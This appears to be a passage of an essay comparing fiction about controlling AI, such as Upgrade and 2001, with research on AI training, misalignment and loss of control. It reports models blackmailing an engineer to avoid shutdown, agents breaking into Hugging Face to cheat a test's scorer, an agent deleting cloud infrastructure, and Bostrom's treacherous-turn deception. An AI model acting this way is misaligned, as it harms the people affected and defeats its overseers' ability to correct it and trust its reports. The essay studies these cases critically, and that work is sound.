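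A survey can measure whether people expect AI to steer them, but it would be a poor way to find out whether it already has. Alex Murphy would say he made his own decisions if a pollster asked him after his first arrest. An earring wearer would say she was very happy with the advice she received. Grey would give a useful answer for most of *Upgrade*, if he could do so without breaking his secrecy agreement, but by the end he would be unable to answer.

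## How the stories affect viewers and AI systems

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told a reporter that people relate to *The Terminator*, may fear machines partly because of that film, or his fear may have come first and made the film memorable. Researchers can't settle this with an opinion poll. They have to compare people who have seen such films with similar people who haven't, and few have tried.

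The same question is odder for AI systems, because a language model learns from text that almost certainly includes plot summaries of *2001*, and its developers then have it play the part of an AI. The evidence about AI systems is in some ways better than the evidence about viewers, because researchers can build two models that differ only in their training text, and no one can do the equivalent with two people.

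### Surveys of viewers

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, studied opinions about autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten the public. In a 2018 study, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which of a number of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons killer robots.

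Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. This effect appeared only among the keenest fans, and the article calls it strong without giving its size.

These people became fans by choice, so their views may come from the films or from whatever drew them to the films. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films probably caused the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first. But a reminder is a weak test of the films' influence, because an American who grew up with *The Terminator* may already associate armed machines with murder, and a list of titles wouldn't add much. Young and Carpenter's conclusion that killer robot fiction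 has no significant effect on most people therefore goes a little further than their experiment supports. They also note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition, but people often don't know where they got an idea.

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found something close to the opposite among older people. In a survey of 379 adults with an average age of 66, those who remembered more film robots were less anxious about robots. People who recalled human-like or sympathetic robots also had more positive attitudes. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the relationship seemed to hold even for threatening robots. The films people recalled most included *Star Wars*, *Wall-E* and *The Terminator*. None of the listed films is really a host story, though *I, Robot*, in which household robots turn on their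 owners, comes fairly close.

Participants could name up to three robot films. Of the 379, 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three, so the study compares people who remembered different numbers of films and includes nobody who remembered none. The university's headline suggests that robots in films may make people more accepting of them, but people who already like robots will probably watch more films about them and remember them better.

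These results don't necessarily conflict with Young and Carpenter's, since a person can want a robot to fetch pills and still object to an armed one. A separate study is closer to the fear in the host stories. Penn State's *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, fear robot masters* reports that older adults were comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers but less likely to use ones that make their own decisions. Sundar, who also worked on this study, said older adults worried about losing "control over social order to robots". The researchers suggest that the media may have shaped these attitudes.

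In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked more directly about films. They surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Most respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, and few thought it could feel emotion. Those who believed that entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as potential emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as a threat to jobs or as tools of surveillance. The relationship was statistically significant, but the influence could easily run the other way, because people who already expect a robot apocalypse would find films like *Terminator 2* more realistic.

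Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *2001*, *Her*, *Terminator 2* and other works to focus groups of students and staff at their university. They used the discussions to write survey questions and did not measure whether the clips changed anyone's mind.

### Experiments with films and stories

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films, a method that can separate cause from correlation. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine.

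Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. Their willingness to use one averaged 0.16 points higher, which could easily be chance. With so few students, the film might have lowered willingness by a third of a point or raised it by two-thirds. Two weeks later the differences were almost the same.

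The paper also reports an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots suited them better, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so the later links are correlations. A student who already liked the idea of robots might have scored higher on all three measures.

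*Robot and Frank* starts as a host story might, with a machine helping a man who no longer manages well alone, but the two become friends. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology created through human arrogance might have more negative effects. They also describe earlier work by Rapp and colleagues, who found that people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but less so when the setting was fantastic. Viewers may likewise rely less on information from *Upgrade* because it is set in 2046.

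In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, the effect they are usually blamed for. The study was not about AI, but it is a reason to be careful about guessing what viewers learn from a film such as *Upgrade*, which might leave someone more afraid of billionaires than of implants.

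None of these experiments used a host story, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used one. Bode and colleagues wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) that researchers still knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public. Fears may also shape the stories. Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of the English-language research, traces forerunners of science fiction's machines to myths and collective fears. People may have feared being controlled before there were films about it, so a match between film plots and the fears reported in polls doesn't show which came first.

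A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show *Upgrade* to half of a group and a revenge film without AI to the other half, then ask everyone, that day and again some weeks later, about losing control of AI. They could also stop *Upgrade* for some viewers just before Keen's confession, so that those viewers see the implant overrule a man but don't learn that the implant planned everything. This would show whether the loss of control or the machine's scheming frightens people more.

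### How fiction gets into a language model

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model. Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have the program predict how each passage continues, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The result is a *base model*, which will continue almost any text. Given the first lines of a recipe, it will usually write the rest of the recipe.

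If developers give a base model a passage in which an AI assistant finds out that someone is about to switch it off, the model will continue with something that fits the text it learned from. That text includes plot summaries and fan discussions, as well as news reports and technical papers about how AI might deceive people. In *post-training*, the developers use examples and scores to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This changes its behaviour a great deal but may leave some earlier tendencies in place.

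Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. Fiction could contribute to this, because a model trained on many descriptions of misaligned AI might behave like the machines in them. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. A film affects its viewers differently, because they aren't asked to behave like the AI in it, such as STEM in *Upgrade*.

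### Models trained on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model was small compared with the leading commercial systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained the first version on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, as well as text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text. They trained two further versions on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and behaved either well or badly. Other language models had written these nearly 15 million documents in forms such as news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and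 film plot summaries.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One question asks the model to design its successor. The model can choose a successor that pursues the developers' goals, or one that appears to follow the developers but pursues the model's own values.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on questions based on articles and similar material about AI safety. In the last column, the models had been through post-training and also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

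| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI, only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Extra text about aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |

Adding text about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions based on textbooks, for which the researchers had produced no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Post-training reduced the effect from 36 points to 22 when the models had no instruction about being helpful or harmless. The rates were then 35% with ordinary text and 13% with the text about aligned AI added.

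The results for misaligned text are harder to interpret. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% is weak evidence that the extra text taught the model to prefer bad behaviour. The text made no difference on the textbook questions. But when the researchers added it only at the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 74%, and this model still did worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

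Yet the model trained on bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one after post-training, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. So dark stories about AI don't always make a model worse in the end, and it seems to matter a good deal when the model learns from them.

The main experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with depictions of evil computers, and the artificial documents mixed fiction with other kinds of writing. The researchers tested two sets of positive stories separately. One consisted of public domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other followed a virtuous character through many places and conflicts.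 Both sets did much worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions.

Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the stories worked less well than the other documents. Much of a story's text describes scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply the example of a loyal companion on a raft to a question about deceiving its developers. The other documents also resembled the test questions much more closely, which may be the main reason they worked so well.

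The test asks models to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, and models this small couldn't carry out most of the schemes in the questions. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results varied by chance. They also used a fairly basic form of post-training, so a company's more thorough methods might remove more or less of the effect.

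### The blackmail test and "Teaching Claude Why"

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model is told to serve American interests and can read a company's emails, which reveal that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that they couldn't pursue their goal if someone switched them off. One called using the affair "an ethical gray area" and then justified it.

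The computer in *2001* also learns of its own disconnection by eavesdropping, and the resemblance interested the researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude 4 behaved as it did. Training meant to make the model behave well might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have picked up bad habits from training for other skills. They now think the third explanation is largely responsible, which is that the model's safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

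According to the researchers, nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats with a user, but in the blackmail test the model works by itself and uses tools, such as a function that sends emails. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats, results on such tests improved faster, even though the chats never required them.

They also suggest that the model treats the test as the beginning of "a dramatic story" and continues it as stories about AI tend to continue. As evidence, they varied the AI's name in a test that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude.

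The researchers then had a language model write stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and didn't mention blackmail. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on some ordinary chats significantly reduced its misbehaviour on the tests.

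A larger experiment combined stories with other documents about the constitution and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

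### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

The press turned the explanation into a claim that science fiction had caused Claude to blackmail people. But Kutasov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and write only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Their post puts most of the blame on gaps in Anthropic's own safety training.

The drop from 65% to 19% doesn't show that bad stories caused the model's bad behaviour. Good stories could have improved the model whatever the cause, and the experiment combined them with documents that weren't stories. Kutasov and colleagues also tried a different remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to nearly zero on a group of three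 tests that included blackmail. This result doesn't show that a lack of such advice caused the misbehaviour, either.

The quality of the explanations in the training data also mattered. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This fits the idea that Claude 4 hadn't learned enough about why such behaviour was wrong, which could be true wherever it had learned about blackmail.

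The effect of the name also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have treated an unfamiliar name as a character in a story. Or it may have tied its good behaviour to the name Claude, because Anthropic had trained it to behave well as Claude. This can happen even if a model has never read any science fiction. In a related experiment, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

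Even if the model was continuing a story, the story may not have been about AI. HAL kills the crew and STEM lies to Grey, but neither threatens to expose an affair. Human characters in thrillers often make that threat, as do people in the news. A model trained without any stories about evil computers might still blackmail someone if it had a goal, faced a threat and had access to a compromising email.

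To test the claim, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with science fiction about AI and once without it, then give both versions the same safety training and blackmail test. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a model like Claude. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' study comes closest. Removing most text about AI lowered its misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that such text contributes to them. But the filter also removed non-fiction, the model was much smaller than Claude, and the test asked it to choose an answer rather than send an email.

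Science fiction may well have contributed to the blackmail, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause or how much it contributed. Saying that fiction "caused" the blackmail is also misleading because, although Anthropic couldn't change what people had written about AI, it could and did change its safety training. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never chose blackmail or similar misbehaviour in this group of tests, but warns that other situations might still produce harmful behaviour.

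Neither study gives novelists much reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even when the ordinary text about AI stayed in the training data. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. A version of *Upgrade* in which STEM thinks about keeping Grey's body and then gives it back might therefore be more useful as training text than no *Upgrade* at all.

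## How the stories compare with researchers' accounts of losing control

After the fight in Serk's kitchen, STEM gives Grey his body back, and he carries on as though he were still in charge. By Chin and colleagues' account, he has already lost part of his control, because he relies on a chip whose goal he doesn't share.

These researchers define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and they list four requirements for it. A person must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. He needs a working *control loop*, in which he senses what is going on, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result. He needs *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics (the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves) for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in his way. Anything he uses to reach his goals must pursue aims that fit his own.

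Most of the researchers' examples involve a delivery company and its trucks. A driver with the sun in his eyes has a fault in his control loop, because he cannot sense the road. A company whose driver steals the truck and its load has an alignment problem. The company has lost control of its delivery, even though the thief is in full control of what he is doing.

### The four requirements applied to Grey

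STEM is roughly that driver.

| Stage of *Upgrade* | Setting goals | Sensing, deciding and acting | Capacity | Aligned aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed, before the operation | Works | He can decide but hardly act | Very little | No implant yet |
| Implant with its safeguard | Works | Works, but he misjudges STEM | More than he has ever had | Fails without his knowing |
| After the hacker removes the safeguard | He changes his mind, but his body carries on | STEM acts for him | Too little to stop STEM | Fails openly |
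| In the dream | Only goals in an imaginary world | He senses nothing real | None | STEM no longer needs his help |

Alignment fails as soon as Grey has the implant, but he can't tell for about three-quarters of an hour of the film. Chin and colleagues say that two parties' goals need to be compatible only where the parties interact, so a delivery company, for example, needn't care whether its driver is learning the guitar. STEM wants a human body and Grey wants to find his wife's killers, and for most of the film both goals require Grey's body to be able to move and hunt the killers. Grey couldn't have aligned their goals in advance because STEM kept its own hidden.

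STEM's hidden aim also damages Grey's control loop. Chin and colleagues borrow the cybernetics theorem that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to control. Grey still sees and hears accurately, but he makes bad decisions because he thinks of STEM as a clever tool.

The hacker scene illustrates a trade-off that researchers describe between capacity and alignment. A rule that keeps a subordinate in line usually also limits what the subordinate can do, which is why companies give people with difficult jobs some freedom. STEM's input guard is a rule of this kind. Removing it lets STEM keep Grey on his feet when Keen tries to shut STEM down, but also lets STEM drive him to Fisk against his will. Grey can't take back the freedom he has given STEM, as a manager usually can with an employee.

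The researchers' closest parallel to the dream is a patient in a coma, who still exists and may recover but cannot set any goals. They add that losing control doesn't automatically harm anyone, and the patient may not suffer at all. Grey is presumably happier in the dream than at any time since the shooting. Under their definition, his happiness doesn't affect whether he is in control, which seems right, but the definition doesn't cover how bad the loss is for him.

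The four requirements also overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Perhaps the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, or perhaps NASA's aim of launching often conflicted with its aim of launching safely. Each description suggests a different remedy. Grey's loss of control can also be described in two ways, one suggesting an off switch that STEM couldn't reach and the other a way to find out STEM's aims.

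### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI's aims might stay hidden for as long as STEM's do. In his scenario, an AI with aims its makers would reject cooperates while it is weak, because they could otherwise alter it or switch it off. Once they can no longer stop it, it acts on its own aims. Bostrom called this change a *treacherous turn*.

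He was arguing against the seemingly sensible plan of keeping a new AI in a closed environment, watching how it behaves and releasing it if it behaves well. Good behavior there wouldn't show that the AI was friendly, because an unfriendly one that understood its position would behave well too.

*Upgrade* follows this argument closely. STEM asks for permission while the guard is in place and Keen can still switch it off, and stops asking once the guard is gone and he no longer can. When STEM gives Grey's body back in the kitchen, it shows the sort of good behaviour that Bostrom thinks proves nothing. The film differs from Bostrom's account mainly in scale, and in having a hacker free STEM rather than STEM freeing itself by becoming more intelligent.

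The other scheming machines fit the researchers' accounts less well. Colossus starts making demands almost as soon as it is running. Its makers have already given it the missiles and sealed it in a mountain, so it has nothing to gain by pretending. Proteus, in *Demon Seed*, asks its maker outright when he will let it out, which a machine planning to surprise him would be unlikely to do.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no pretence. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and everyone is delighted with it. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, and it could have answered honestly if anyone had asked about its intentions. This is closer to the whispering earring than to STEM, because the AI harms the sponsor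 by giving him the happiness it was meant to provide.

The argument is hard to test because, if good behaviour proves nothing, even a long record of it can't show that an AI isn't being deceptive. One reply is that systems would probably become able to try such deception before they were good at it, so some early attempts should fail where people can see them. That makes the idea easier to test, but only if clumsy attempts do come first and someone is looking for them.

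### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way of losing control in which no AI needs to plot or even want power. They start with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but economies and governments also depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work.

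The researchers use the example of buying a coffee. A customer can buy one because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. If AI can do her job better and more cheaply, she loses her wages and then her influence as a customer. A state funded by taxes on AI companies rather than on workers has less reason to care what she thinks. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their profits to get the laws they want.

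In the milder version, which the paper calls *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't afford food or land because machines outbid them. According to the paper, people might notice and still fail to stop it, since the institutions they would use to resist are under the same pressure, and nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

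*Manna* comes closest to the researchers' accounts. Its software starts as a convenience and spreads because it saves money, and the workers end up with no employer to move to. In "The Perfect Match," Christian Rinn makes the argument about competition when he says that destroying his company would only make room for a worse one. "The Evitable Conflict" shows a comfortable loss of control, in which human officials still sign the orders.

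The earring is an inexact match for gradual disempowerment. Its wearers lose their judgement, whereas people could be disempowered while staying as capable as they are now, if very little depended on what they decided. Gradual disempowerment also has no particular host, which may be why novelists and film-makers have mostly left it alone.

Chin and colleagues summarise a paper by Adam Bales (2024) that divides disempowerment differently. In *domination*, AI systems exercise power over people, as Colossus does. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want, as happens to the workers in *Manna*. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Asimov's officials have reached that point and seem untroubled by it.

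*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because advanced chips and data centres depend on stable governments and on many companies working together. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep that up, and the process could stall partway. Kulveit and colleagues' case is stronger for scenarios in which the economy keeps growing and nobody has an obvious reason to stop.

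Loss of control can also be gradual at first and then sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as many small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, with no single AI responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar point in its newsletter interview *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026). The interview compares how people would lose control to how a Hemingway character goes bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and contrasts this with Hollywood's version, which happens overnight with blinking red lights. That description of Hollywood fits *The Terminator*, but in *Upgrade* the loss of control is gradual for about 70 minutes and then very sudden.

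### What counts as loss of control

Policy researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions and found that some cover failures that already happen, while others apply only to highly advanced systems. It proposes three categories instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition in full and adopts it because it leaves out lesser failures and so helps people plan for catastrophes.

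The end of *Upgrade* fits the paper's wording well enough, since Keen and Cortez are dead, Grey is dreaming, and nobody else knows that STEM exists. But the loss of one man's body is hardly a catastrophe on the scale the paper describes. *2001* fits only until Bowman reaches HAL's memory, and its classification depends on whether four deaths make regaining control "extremely costly". Chin and colleagues' definition easily includes both films, but it is broad enough to also include a truck skidding on a wet road.

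Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Each system would then be under somebody's control, so the narrow definition might never apply, even if people in general had lost most of their influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control more broadly, to include people passively giving up control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Under this definition, two people who say they are worried about loss of control may be expecting quite different events.

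### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps and can use software tools. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in on their own to steal the test's solutions.

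Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, an organisation that studies what AI models can do, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

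Chin and colleagues describe a delivery driver who behaves much like this. His company pays him a bonus if he delivers all his parcels within a given day. It counts a parcel as delivered when he scans its barcode at the right address, so he scans the parcels there and keeps them. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill, but the agents pursued the score. OpenAI's control loop also failed at the sensing stage. According to its technical report on the incident (2026), the company traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

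The incident doesn't closely resemble either of the researchers' accounts. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were waiting until they were strong enough to turn on OpenAI, and events moved far too quickly for gradual disempowerment. The incident doesn't match the host stories either, because the agents had no person to advise, inhabit or lock out.

The agents also didn't act as one mind, whereas STEM never has to persuade a second copy of itself. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that looked at what another was doing, judged it malicious and took no part. One refusal among 1,200 doesn't prove much, and agents built on similar models might behave alike without any plan.

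The motive is somewhat uncertain because the investigators had only six days, and OpenAI decided what they could see and what to redact. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, with a few exceptions noted in the report. Another commenter objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The agents' own records were also unreliable, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The incident appears to be part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar cases and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

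### Which parts of the trope have a real counterpart

Dependence has the best evidence. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials by Liu and others (2026) in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away without warning. Those people solved 57% of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' detection of tumours had dropped by 6% when they worked without AI after using it for three months. It also cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot suggested, somewhat as Octavius comes to accept the idea of robbing a bank.

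These are losses of a particular skill or changes of opinion, which are much less severe than a neocortex that has wasted away. According to the report, there is little long-term evidence, and the idea that such losses might add up across society is highly speculative.

People also commonly give AI systems permission in stages, though the systems don't seem to create the need for it as STEM does. People give agents more access because it is useful, and sometimes give more than they meant to. Chin and colleagues give the example of an agent called Kiro, which in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing a 13-hour outage.

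| Part of the trope | In the stories | Outside fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Grey can't walk without STEM; the earring's wearers can't decide without it | Yes. Liu and others' trials and the study of clinicians found lost skills, over short periods |
| Staged permission | STEM gets a yes for each step until it no longer needs one | Partly. People widen agents' access, but for their own reasons |
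| Deception | STEM hides its purpose from the start | Partly. The agents at OpenAI tried to trick the test's scorer; METR did not report a long-term secret aim |
| One scheming mind | STEM, Proteus and Colossus | Not at Hugging Face, where many agents took part and at least one refused |
| Desire for a body | STEM and Proteus | None known |

The row on deception could change fastest. The Singapore Consensus says that today's AI systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in some scenarios. It adds that the evidence is about separate abilities and doesn't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

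The AI's desire for a body is probably the part of these stories that owes most to the needs of film. Companies do put AI into cars and factory robots, but people choose to do this in order to move things. An AI system that wanted to influence the world could do a lot with an internet connection, as the agents at OpenAI did, and would have little use for a human body like Grey's.

### Metaphor or forecast

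Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, would object to comparing a film with reality point by point. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues that science fiction is written as drama for a human audience, not as a prediction of technology, and that writers make machines humanlike and independent for the sake of the drama. She thinks such machines work better as metaphors for human and political concerns. People who take them literally get a distorted idea of the technology and overlook what governments and companies already do with it, such as scoring, nudging and watching people.

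In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton goes further and asks whether the genre is an especially bad place to think about AI. The essay opens with a parable about a town where massacres happen every day and stories in which the murderers' weapons have feelings are popular. The storytellers explain that the stories are mostly for fun but raise serious questions, such as what would happen if "we", which includes both the killers and the people they are killing, lost control of the weapons.

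Walton objects that AI does much of its harm in ways that have no human equivalent. Greater inequality and the loss of knowledge inside institutions don't look like an uprising, so a writer who portrays the harm as an uprising will leave them out. Even novels that borrow ideas from real AI research can muddle them. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara because nobody can see how she thinks, but Klara narrates the book and explains herself very well.

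*Upgrade* has the same fault. At the end, STEM tells Cortez what it wanted and how it got it. Viewers who expect a real system to confess like this have learned something false from the film. At OpenAI, three specialists with access to the agents' messages had to reconstruct a motive, and the one they settled on differed from the company's.

Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, supports the metaphorical reading with a different argument. He applies a theory that each culture's monsters express its anxieties, and suggests that the fear of losing control to AI reflects worries about our independence and the reliability of our judgement. That may well be true of the audience, but people can be anxious about their independence and also be losing it, so it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

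Walton fairly describes, but rejects, the usual reply that stories let people reason about risks they have never faced. On this view, once a scenario is in a story, the public can examine it, dismiss fears that turn out to be unfounded, and consider fears that first sounded far-fetched.

The readers of "The Whispering Earring" did something like this when they worked out a rule for when to take the earring off, proposed a version with an adjustable knob and argued about whether the wearer survives. They could do this in an afternoon, whereas studying how people change over thirty years of following an AI's advice would take decades. But the author decides the machine's goals and whether it achieves them, so a story can help people see what would follow from a premise but is poor evidence of how likely the premise is.

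Hermann's objection is therefore strongest against the lower rows of the table, the scheming mind and the wish for a body. It is much weaker against "The Perfect Match" and *Manna*. A company that nudges its customers towards smoothies and software that scores workers by the minute closely match risks that she herself lists as real, and neither needs to be read as a metaphor.

Fiction may also lead people to take loss of control less seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology complains in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that people in AI policy often treat it as speculative and close to science fiction. If they associate the phrase with a machine that wants a human body, they may dismiss the less dramatic kind of loss that the institute considers most likely, in which AI systems gradually gain influence over social, economic and other decisions.
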